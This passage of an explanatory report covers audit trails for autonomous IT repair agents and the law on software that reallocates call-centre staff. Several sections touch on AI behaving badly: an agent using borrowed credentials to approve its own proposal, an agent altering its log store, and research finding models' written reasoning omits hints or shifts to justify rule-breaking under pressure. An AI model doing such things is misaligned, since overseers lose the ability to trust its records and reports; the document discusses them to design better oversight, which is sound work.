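| Hypotheses | Stuck program on server 7: likely. Bad release: rejected, all ten servers run the same one. Trouble at the bank: rejected, the other nine work | None |
| Proposed action | Restart the checkout program on server 7 only | None |
| Risk check | Passed: load on the other nine rises from 60% to 67%, and the limit is 80% | None |
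| Authority | Standing approval no. 12, signed by the head of payments on 3 November: one restart an hour | Autonomy level, response plan, any approval decision |
| Exact command | "restart checkout, server 7", run at 2:15:05 under the agent's own identity | The command and the tool's input |
| Result | The tool reported success at 2:15:50 | The tool's output |
| Later verification | In the next ten minutes, server 7 failed 1 of 2,040 payments, and the bank's records show the other 2,039 | Whether the agent resolved the incident, and when |

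Microsoft describes only the most commonly queried events in detail, so the product may log more. In its guide to repairs, Microsoft says the trail also includes the diagnosis behind each action and a check afterwards. An engineer would probably have to piece these together from the agent's chat messages and tool outputs. For each call to a model, the listed fields include the number of tokens (fragments of words) but not the text, so the engineer could see that a prompt had 29,828 tokens but not which readings it contained.

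Leaving out the age of a check is a serious gap, because a log of commands and their times would not have revealed the outdated check behind the AWS outage of October 2025. Leaving out the risk check is almost as serious, because nobody could tell later whether the other servers had room for the extra load.

Most published descriptions of agents have a similar gap. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a review of 63 public papers, benchmarks and engineering notes, found that 40 clearly described the tools an agent acts through and 37 clearly described monitoring or traces. But as the review points out, knowing that an agent called another program isn't enough to establish who authorised the call or whether someone independently checked the result.

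### Making the record trustworthy

Giving each agent its own identity limits its access and shows which actions it took. Google requires software to distinguish agents' identities from people's, so that agents never perform actions reserved for people. It also wants a complete, unalterable record for each agent. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes the code-hosting service's simpler arrangement, in which one field marks the actor as an AI agent and another identifies the session.

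If the agent restarts a server with an engineer's credentials, the server's log records the restart under the engineer's name. An engineer who was asleep at the time may have no way to prove it, and one who restarted the wrong server by hand could blame the agent. The problem is more serious if those credentials can also approve requests, because the agent could then approve its own proposal and leave what looks like a human approval.

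When Azure SRE Agent uses an administrator's credentials to run a command, the result includes the administrator's name and a note that the permissions were temporary, so the agent's record identifies both the agent and the administrator. The system that receives the command may log only the administrator's identity, so an investigator would need both logs.

Matching two logs can be awkward. When Azure SRE Agent works on a customer's AWS systems, AWS can log its activity under a session name that, according to Microsoft, each agent keeps across investigations. If the agent handles two incidents at once, the commands for both appear under the same name, and an engineer has to separate them by time or target.

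This requires synchronised clocks. If the clock on server 7 ran seven minutes slow, its log would put the restart at 2:08:05, just before the first failures. An investigator could easily conclude that the restart had caused them.

The agent must also be unable to change the log. If Azure SRE Agent were allowed to modify the log store, it could presumably change the store's settings, though not delete it. Azure does keep a separate log of operations on the store. It would be safer to put the store under another account and let the agent add entries but not edit them.

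A company can make later edits detectable by including in each entry a hash, a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the company should regularly copy the latest one to a place that person can't reach. Even with these measures, the log can still contain entries that were false when written.

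Finally, the company has to keep the telemetry behind each decision. If the shop keeps its action log for a year but deletes payment counts after 30 days, an auditor in month six can read "612 of 1,020" but cannot check it. Storing all telemetry for a year would be expensive, but copying the few readings the agent used into the record costs very little.

### A correct log of a wrong decision

Suppose server 7 was fine and its monitor was faulty. The record up to the restart would look the same as if the server had failed: a clear signal, sensible hypotheses, a passed risk check, valid authority and a successful command. If the restart also reset the monitor, the dashboard would stop showing failures, and the record would appear to show a good repair.

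The bank's records for 2:09 to 2:14 would reveal the mistake by showing that server 7's payments were going through normally. The example record includes the bank's figures only for the period after the restart, when most people would think of checking. To catch false triggers, the shop also needs an independent figure from before the action.

Google's December 2020 outage, which began with a false reading of zero, would have left a similar trail. An auditor who checked only whether the software followed its rules would have found nothing wrong.

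### What the written reasoning leaves out

Google wants its agents to log their "chain of thought", including the signals they used, the hypotheses they considered, their reasons for an action and their confidence. This log gives an investigator useful leads, but the written reasons may not be what produced the action.

In April 2025, Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions, as Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) recounts. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava objected in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. The 2025 figures therefore probably overstate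 the problem, but they are still evidence of it.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) used a different test, removing one written step and checking whether the answer changed. In general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps changed the answer when removed. For OpenAI's o4-mini, which had special training in reasoning, the figure was 74% to 88% on five of six tasks. The tasks were things like judging the sentiment of a text or solving maths problems, so the percentages may not apply to repairs.

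An outage may make an agent's explanations less reliable. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) argues that when an agent can't easily reach its goal within the rules, its explanations shift towards justifying what it did but remain just as fluent. More generally, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

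An investigator can still check the facts in an explanation. In its explanation, the agent ruled out a bad release as the cause because all ten servers ran the same one, and the deployment log will show whether they did. It is much harder to check whether the agent chose a restart because of this evidence or because the last three incidents had ended in one. The shop could remove those three incidents from the inputs, rerun the agent, and see whether it still proposes a restart. One run would prove little, because a model can answer differently each time, but twenty would be informative. The shop can only do this if it saved the inputs and can still run the same model.

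### How companies use the trail

An audit trail is most obviously useful for reconstructing an incident. If engineers were also making changes, an agent's log records only part of what happened. Google therefore built a system that collects people's actions and hypotheses from chat messages, incident notes and typed commands and puts them in chronological order. Elastic recommends copying the evidence, the decision and the result into an incident case, which lasts longer than the record of a single run.

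Companies can also review a random sample of the actions that nobody approved. If 1% of a large number of actions are wrong, 300 random reviews will probably include at least one:

chance of at least one wrong action = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The sample contains three wrong actions on average, but the reviewer still has to recognise one. At the 39% success rate from the experiment with hidden code defects, the chance of finding at least one drops to about 69%. Reviewers of old repairs may do better, since they can see what happened next.

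A purely random sample can also miss rare actions. If an agent carried out 5,000 actions and ten of them were failovers, a sample of 300 has about a 54% chance of containing no failovers. The shop should review all ten and draw the other 290 from the rest. It should also sample alerts on which the agent took no action, or it will never find the breaches that the agent wrongly dismissed.

Overrides are useful evidence while people still approve actions. Elastic suggests tracking how often reviewers edit or decline proposals, how long requests wait, how often the service improves afterwards, and how often a repair creates a new problem. The shop could also record how long each reviewer spends on a request, since someone who approves 20 restarts in four seconds each has probably not looked at the evidence.

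Once the agent acts alone, people override it by undoing its work. If an engineer takes server 7 out of service ten minutes after the restart, the log entry for that change should link to the agent's action. Otherwise, the log shows two successful operations and no sign that the engineer disagreed. Microsoft offers a query that counts the incidents its agent resolved and those it helped with, but a needless restart after a false trigger could be counted as a resolved incident.

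### Change control in European finance

For some companies, the audit trail is also legal evidence. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It would cover the bank that processes the shop's payments but not the shop. Unlike the EU's AI Act, DORA applies whether or not the software uses AI.

DORA requires firms to ensure that all changes to their IT systems are "recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified in a controlled manner". They must base their procedures on a risk assessment, and management must approve the process. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) adds that whoever approves a change must be independent of those who request it or carry it out. The firm must also document the change's purpose, scope, timing and expected outcome, and have a way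 to abort or recover from a change that fails.

The articles on change management don't mention pre-approved changes, so whether an agent may act under a standing approval is a matter of interpretation. A narrow class of changes can probably satisfy the text, because the law requires approval of every change but doesn't explicitly require a person to approve each one separately at the time. The bank could, for example, define the class as returning the payment program to its previous release, one server at a time. The bank has already tested that release and can rehearse the rollback. A team independent of the one that runs the agent can assess the risk and approve the class, and the agent can record and verify each rollback.

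A supervisor might object that, according to the Commission, changes carry inherent risks regardless of their scale. This is a good argument against exempting small changes from control, but a weaker one against a standing approval that still requires changes to be tested, recorded and verified. Aquilina, writing as an official of Malta's financial regulator in *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, says that firms must assess material changes for their effect on critical functions and test them before deployment. The word "material" suggests some room for a lighter process for other changes, but a rollback of a bank's payment program could well be material.

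A broad approval, such as permission to run any command that restores the payment service, would be very hard to defend, because nobody can test or assess a change before knowing what it is. For the same reason, a standing approval can't sensibly cover a patch that an AI model writes during an outage.

A plain restart may not count as a change, since it leaves the software as it was. The Commission covers restart and rollback procedures in its rules on running IT systems, separately from those on change management. A rollback replaces software, so it probably has to meet both sets of rules.

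Firms can also treat a repair as an emergency change, which they may document, assess and approve after carrying it out. This suits an unfamiliar failure at 3 a.m. but not routine automation, because an agent that made 300 emergency changes a month would leave people with 300 approvals to work through. Reviewing a sample would not be enough, since the text does not exempt the remaining changes.

The Commission's logging rules meet most of the requirements for a trustworthy record. Firms must log changes, capacity management and system operations, protect the logs from tampering, detect when logging fails and synchronise their clocks. They must also be able to identify at all times which user took an action, which is difficult if an agent uses an engineer's login. The rules set no retention period, so each firm must choose one that suits the log's purpose and the risk. The Commission also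 tells firms to use reports from other departments and outside sources, as well as logs, to detect problems.

DORA requires regular internal audits by people with enough IT knowledge and independence. An auditor who examines a standing approval should ask which version of the agent the bank tested. If the bank has since switched to a new model, the approval may rest on tests of an agent that no longer makes the decisions. The bank could avoid this by suspending each approval when the model or its instructions change, until someone has repeated the tests.

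## Automatic reallocation of staff and the law on it

The online shop also runs a telephone helpline. The helpline's service-level indicator is the share of calls that staff answer within 20 seconds, and its objective is 80%. If the helpline misses this objective, it has too few people answering calls, so the remediation is to change somebody's break, duties or working hours.

Managers usually publish the schedule days or weeks ahead, based on a forecast of calls. On the day, software compares the forecast with the actual volume of calls. Amazon Connect, AWS's call-centre product, updates its prediction of the volume for the rest of the day every 15 minutes, according to AWS's *Amazon Connect Customer Forecasting, Capacity Planning, and Scheduling*. If the helpline needs more people than the schedule provides, software can move breaks, give phone calls to people who normally answer e-mail,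 or offer extra hours. On a quiet day it can offer people time off, usually unpaid.

### How many people the phones need

Call centres commonly turn a forecast into a number of staff with the Erlang C formula, named after Agner Krarup Erlang, who studied telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century. Suppose the helpline expects 100 calls in half an hour (1,800 seconds) and each takes 180 seconds:

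workload A = 100 × 180 ÷ 1,800 = 10

Ten people could handle this if each call began just as another ended. Real calls come in bunches, so with only ten people the queue would keep growing. For any larger number of people, N, the formula gives the chance that a caller has to wait:

X = (Aᴺ ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − A)

Y = 1 + A + A² ÷ 2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹ ÷ (N − 1)!

chance of waiting = X ÷ (X + Y)

Here N! means N × (N − 1) × … × 1. With thirteen people, X is about 6,959 and Y about 17,435, so 28.5% of callers have to wait. Some of them wait less than 20 seconds, which still counts as a success:

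service level = 1 − chance of waiting × e^(−(N − A) × 20 ÷ 180)

with thirteen people: 1 − 0.285 × 0.717 = 79.6%

| People answering | Calls answered within 20 seconds | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 39% | 123 seconds |
| 12 | 64% | 40 seconds |
| 13 | 79.6% | 17 seconds |
| 14 | 89% | 8 seconds |
| 16 | 97% | 2 seconds |

Since 79.6% is below 80%, the software requests a fourteenth person. Adding that person shortens the average caller's wait by about nine seconds. A manager might reasonably decide that this isn't worth somebody's day off, but a rule that only compares two numbers can't take that into account. Losing two of the thirteen would matter more, because the average wait with eleven people is about two minutes.

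Suppose a software fault leaves two finished calls open in the records for half an hour each, although the people who took them have moved on to other callers. The extra 3,600 seconds raise the average over 100 calls from 180 seconds to 216, and the workload appears to be 12 instead of 10. At that workload, fifteen people would reach 75.8% and sixteen would reach 85.9%, so the formula gives sixteen. If fourteen are on shift, the helpline calls in two more people because of the error.

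A supervisor could find the mistake by checking the median call length, which would still be about three minutes because two odd records in 100 barely affect it. The telephone company's record of when each call ended would be a fully independent check.

Erlang C also assumes that calls arrive at random around a steady average and that nobody hangs up. In practice some callers hang up, which shortens the queue, so the formula tends to overestimate the staff needed when waits are long.

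### Who has to agree to a change

NICE, a maker of call-centre software, lets companies write their own staffing rules. According to NICE's *Manage Workforce Intelligence Rules*, a company can make a rule automatic or require an authorised user to accept its action first. In NICE's example, the software assigns phone calls to chat and e-mail staff once the longest wait reaches eight minutes, and stops when it falls to five. The gap between the two thresholds makes repeated switching less likely. But the software checks every minute, and staff in the example get phone duty at 10:01 and lose it at 10:02. Only their team leaders are e-mailed, so the staff may not know about the change until a call arrives.

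A rule of this kind can have only one condition, so it can't also check the e-mail backlog, which grows while those people are on the phone.

The choice of measure can also keep people on phone duty for too long. NICE's *Workforce Intelligence* describes a rule that moves e-mail staff to the phones when the service level falls below 78%, and the service-level measure it lists is a running figure for the whole day. Suppose the helpline answers only 240 of its 400 morning calls in time, and then 90% of its afternoon calls. The running figure gets back to 78% after x afternoon calls:

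(240 + 0.9x) ÷ (400 + x) = 0.78, so x = 600

At 200 calls an hour, the e-mail staff would stay on the phones for three hours after the queue had recovered.

If the company chooses manual approval, a manager clicks "Accept" or "Deny" and can add a comment of up to 150 characters, according to NICE's *Additional Workforce Intelligence Tasks*. An accepted action takes effect immediately. By default, NICE's software sends no notifications, so a manager who isn't watching the page may accept a request after the queue has cleared.

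Software from Dialpad, another maker, moves breaks without asking anyone once a company has switched the feature on. Dialpad's *Schedule Optimizations* explains that if a call runs into a worker's break, the software delays the break by the length of the overrun, up to the length of the break. If a 15-minute break is due at noon and the call ends at 12:20, the software moves the break to 12:15, which leaves the worker ten minutes. Any time spent writing up the call comes out of those ten minutes, but the schedule still shows a full break.

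In Dialpad's *Agent Redeployment*, a human administrator decides who moves between tasks. The administrator picks a worker from a list, sees the projected effect on staffing and confirms the move. The change applies immediately, and the worker gets a message. The administrator can't move anyone who is in a meeting or on a break.

Automated systems generally offer changes to paid hours instead of imposing them. Intradiem's *Future-Ready Staffing Solution for Call Centers* describes software that offers voluntary overtime or time off when staffing and demand no longer match, then updates the schedule. AWS's *Amazon Connect launches the ability for agents to exchange shifts* (2025) suggests approving shift swaps automatically for agents who handle routine enquiries, and having a supervisor decide for those who serve customers in areas such as healthcare.

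| Change | Manager's approval | Worker's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Phone calls for e-mail staff (NICE) | Optional | None described |
| Break moved after a long call (Dialpad) | None, but an administrator can reverse it | None described |
| Move to another task (Dialpad) | An administrator decides | None; the worker gets a message |
| Overtime or time off (Intradiem) | Optional for time off | Required |
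| Shift swap (AWS) | Optional | Required |

The makers of these systems ask for a worker's agreement when paid hours change, but describe no such step when the work or the break changes. Even a voluntary offer can be hard to refuse if the company keeps track of who refused. Intradiem says companies can use performance figures when they automatically select people for time off.

### Evidence on overrides and stable schedules

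Managers can overrule much of this software. Field studies of similar decisions suggest that they should overrule it only when they have information it lacks. In a field experiment published in 2020, Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha studied merchants at a car-parts retailer who could override a tool for deciding what to stock. The overrides lowered profitability by almost 6% overall, but raised it for products whose sales were still growing, where past sales were presumably a poor guide.

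In a 2009 study, Robert Fildes and colleagues compared more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies with actual sales. Managers' small corrections often made the forecasts worse, while large ones tended to improve them. Upward corrections were less reliable than downward ones. By analogy, a helpline manager who adds one person "to be safe" is making a small upward correction, the least promising kind. A manager who knows that this morning's newsletter had the wrong price in it has a good reason to add five. The study did not cover staff schedules or measure the effect on workers.

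There is better evidence on the schedules themselves. *Doing Well by Doing Good* reports a randomised experiment in 28 Gap clothing stores around San Francisco and Chicago, which ran for nine months from November 2015. The 19 treatment stores introduced five changes, according to Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity*. Among them were fixed start and end times for shifts and a core schedule that gave people the same shifts every week. Sales rose by 3.3% and labour use fell by 1.8%:

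productivity = 1.033 ÷ 0.982 ≈ 1.05, a rise of about 5%

The researchers counted every treatment store, including any where managers didn't follow the new practices. The result therefore measures the effect of telling managers to offer stable schedules, which is usually smaller than the effect would be if all of them complied. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018), an earlier report on the same experiment, put the rise in sales at 7%. The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment included only 28 stores. The team also found that more predictable schedules could improve workers' sleep and reduce their stress.

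Software that adjusts staffing every few minutes is based on the assumption that flexibility saves money. The Gap stores made money by giving up some flexibility, apparently because people worked harder and came late less often. Call centres may differ, since a caller who waits three minutes notices a staff shortage more than a customer browsing shirts does. But a company that counts only the hours it saves will overlook any resulting loss of effort and punctuality.

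The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. In its 2025 results, 90% of managers in the United States said their firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The definition includes even programs that record working time, so these figures don't measure how many firms let software change workers' shifts.

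About 60% of the managers said the tools improved their decisions. Nearly two-thirds of those who used them had at least one concern, most often that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision (28%). Another 27% said they couldn't follow the software's logic, which makes it hard to override sensibly. The survey covered only managers, who judged their own decisions. EPRS's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a study for the European Parliament, reports that most tools assist managers rather than replace them, yet often make work more intense even with human oversight.

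### Why a lost rest day has no rollback

The shop can move five servers back without harm if it sent them to the wrong group. If the helpline calls in two people because of a false reading, the supervisor can send them home an hour later, but they have already travelled to work, paid for childcare or cancelled a visit. Another day off the following week replaces the hours, but not the visit or the rest they needed before the next shift.

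Dialpad's "Revert" button puts a moved break back in its old place in the schedule. If that time has passed, the button corrects the record, but the worker still hasn't had the break.

When an automated system's mistake costs a worker wages, the company can pay them later. Suppose the system wrongly reports low call volume and offers unpaid time off, and a worker on $20 an hour accepts three hours. The company can pay the missing $60 once it finds the mistake, but the worker may have needed the money sooner. The company might also miss the mistake, because the log will show that the worker accepted the offer freely.

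False readings also reduce staff goodwill. Someone who gives up two Saturdays for a queue that didn't exist may ignore the third request, even if it is genuine.

A helpline usually has time to check before reallocating staff. With thirteen people working instead of fourteen, a ten-minute delay adds about five minutes of waiting in total, spread across about 33 callers. A checkout outage of the same length could cost thousands of dollars. The case for acting without approval is therefore much weaker for a helpline, unless so many people are missing that the queue keeps growing.

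### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, most of which are listed by purpose in Annex III. The list includes AI that makes decisions affecting the terms of a working relationship, allocates tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits, or monitors and evaluates their performance.

Whether staffing software is high-risk under the act depends largely on how it picks people. An AI system that offers overtime to those with the best sales figures probably is, since it uses their behaviour to decide who gets the work. A system that only forecasts 100 calls and calculates that 14 people are needed probably isn't, because it doesn't choose among individuals. The act also exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people.

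NICE's eight-minute rule may fall outside the act, because the EU's lawmakers explained that they did not mean to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. The act is unlikely to apply to a fixed rule, even though such a rule can take away a worker's break just as an AI model can. The OECD also notes that AI laws cover only some of the tools in its survey.

Annex III also lists AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, which includes cloud providers, data centres and the companies that run the internet's address directory. Agents that repair cloud services probably don't count as safety components, because the lawmakers describe a safety component as something that directly protects the physical infrastructure, or people and property, and is not necessary for the service to function. Their examples are systems that monitor water pressure or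 control fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

An agent that restarts servers or reroutes traffic would therefore usually fall outside the category, even at a provider whose failure would stop thousands of other companies from operating. An agent that reroutes emergency calls is harder to classify, because a mistake could lead to deaths. The shop's checkout isn't critical infrastructure.

For high-risk systems, three articles matter most here:

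- Article 12 requires the maker to build in automatic logging, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can effectively oversee. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.
- Article 26 requires the company using the system to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

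Article 26 also requires the company to ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A record full of calls that ended half an hour ago would be hard to defend under that rule. The logging duty in Article 12 helps less, because it specifies the contents of a log in detail only for certain systems that identify people by their bodies or faces. A staffing system could presumably comply by recording "216 seconds, sixteen people needed" without keeping the two call records that would reveal the mistake.

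None of these duties applies yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for Annex III systems, including those for employment and critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and all three articles are in those sections. A system that a private company already uses before that date will be covered only if its design later changes significantly. A call centre that installs its software in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years.

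### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has separate rules, in the Platform Work Directive, for people who get their work through apps, such as delivery riders and drivers. The directive applies whether or not the software counts as AI, and its main rules on automated management protect self-employed people as well as employees.

Under Article 10, a platform must assess how its automated decisions affect workers at least every two years, with the workers' representatives involved. It must have enough staff to do this, and they must have the authority to override the software. The directive protects these staff from dismissal or other punishment for overriding it. A person must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm.

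Article 11 of the directive gives workers the right to an explanation of an automated decision and, for significant decisions, a human review. If a worker asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks, which is a long time for a courier who has lost a Saturday's deliveries. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

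EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) reported in late November that three countries had done so and that eight, including Germany, had not published a draft. By the deadline, four had written it into law (Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia), according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Several others had laws covering parts of the directive. The European Commission can take late countries to court, but until a country acts, a worker there generally can't rely on the directive against a private platform.

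Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* defines a platform as a business that provides a service at least partly by electronic means and at a customer's request, organises paid work by individuals as an essential part of that service, and uses automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. A company that offers helpline shifts to freelancers through an app could well qualify.

The directive probably wouldn't cover the shop's own helpline, because the shop sells goods and employs its staff in the ordinary way. It is less clear whether it covers a firm that answers calls for other companies. If it doesn't, the same software can move the breaks of that firm's employees, and they have none of the directive's rights to a review.

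### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018 and covers both platforms and ordinary employers. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for example where a contract makes such a decision necessary, but even then the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

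A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software proposes. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this in April 2023, in a case about drivers whom Uber had shut out of its app for alleged fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic, so it treated the decisions as automated. In a related case, it held that Uber's automatic matching of drivers with rides also affected them significantly.

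These rulings matter for a call centre where a manager accepts 200 staffing changes an hour. The manager has an average of 18 seconds for each change, so the company would have trouble showing that the manager had considered every one.

Article 22 does not cover decisions with minor effects. It is unlikely to cover moving one break by ten minutes, but it might cover repeatedly withholding shifts from someone who depends on the income. It is less clear how a court would treat a hundred small changes to one person's breaks over a year. The article also does not cover decisions in which a person plays a genuine part, even if that person relies on the same false reading as the software.

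### Extra pay for late changes in Oregon

Oregon's predictive scheduling law regulates changes to workers' schedules and, like the Digital Operational Resilience Act, applies whether or not the employer uses AI. It requires large retail, hospitality and food-service employers to give workers their schedules 14 days ahead. Workers can refuse shifts that the employer adds later. If they accept one, they normally get an extra hour's pay. If the employer cancels a shift, they get half pay for the hours they lose.

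If a large Oregon store calls in two sales assistants at $20 an hour because of a false reading, it owes them a total of $40 on top of their wages. If it cancels a six-hour shift the day before, it owes the worker $60. These amounts are small, but the employer pays them even if nobody finds out that the reading was wrong, so it has a reason to check the reading before changing the schedule.

The law has exceptions that suit automated offers. An employer doesn't owe the extra pay for changes of 30 minutes or less, for swaps that workers arrange among themselves, or when someone on a voluntary standby list agrees to work. The law covers only companies in the three industries that have at least 500 employees worldwide, so a firm whose only business is running call centres can cancel a shift the night before and owe nothing under it.
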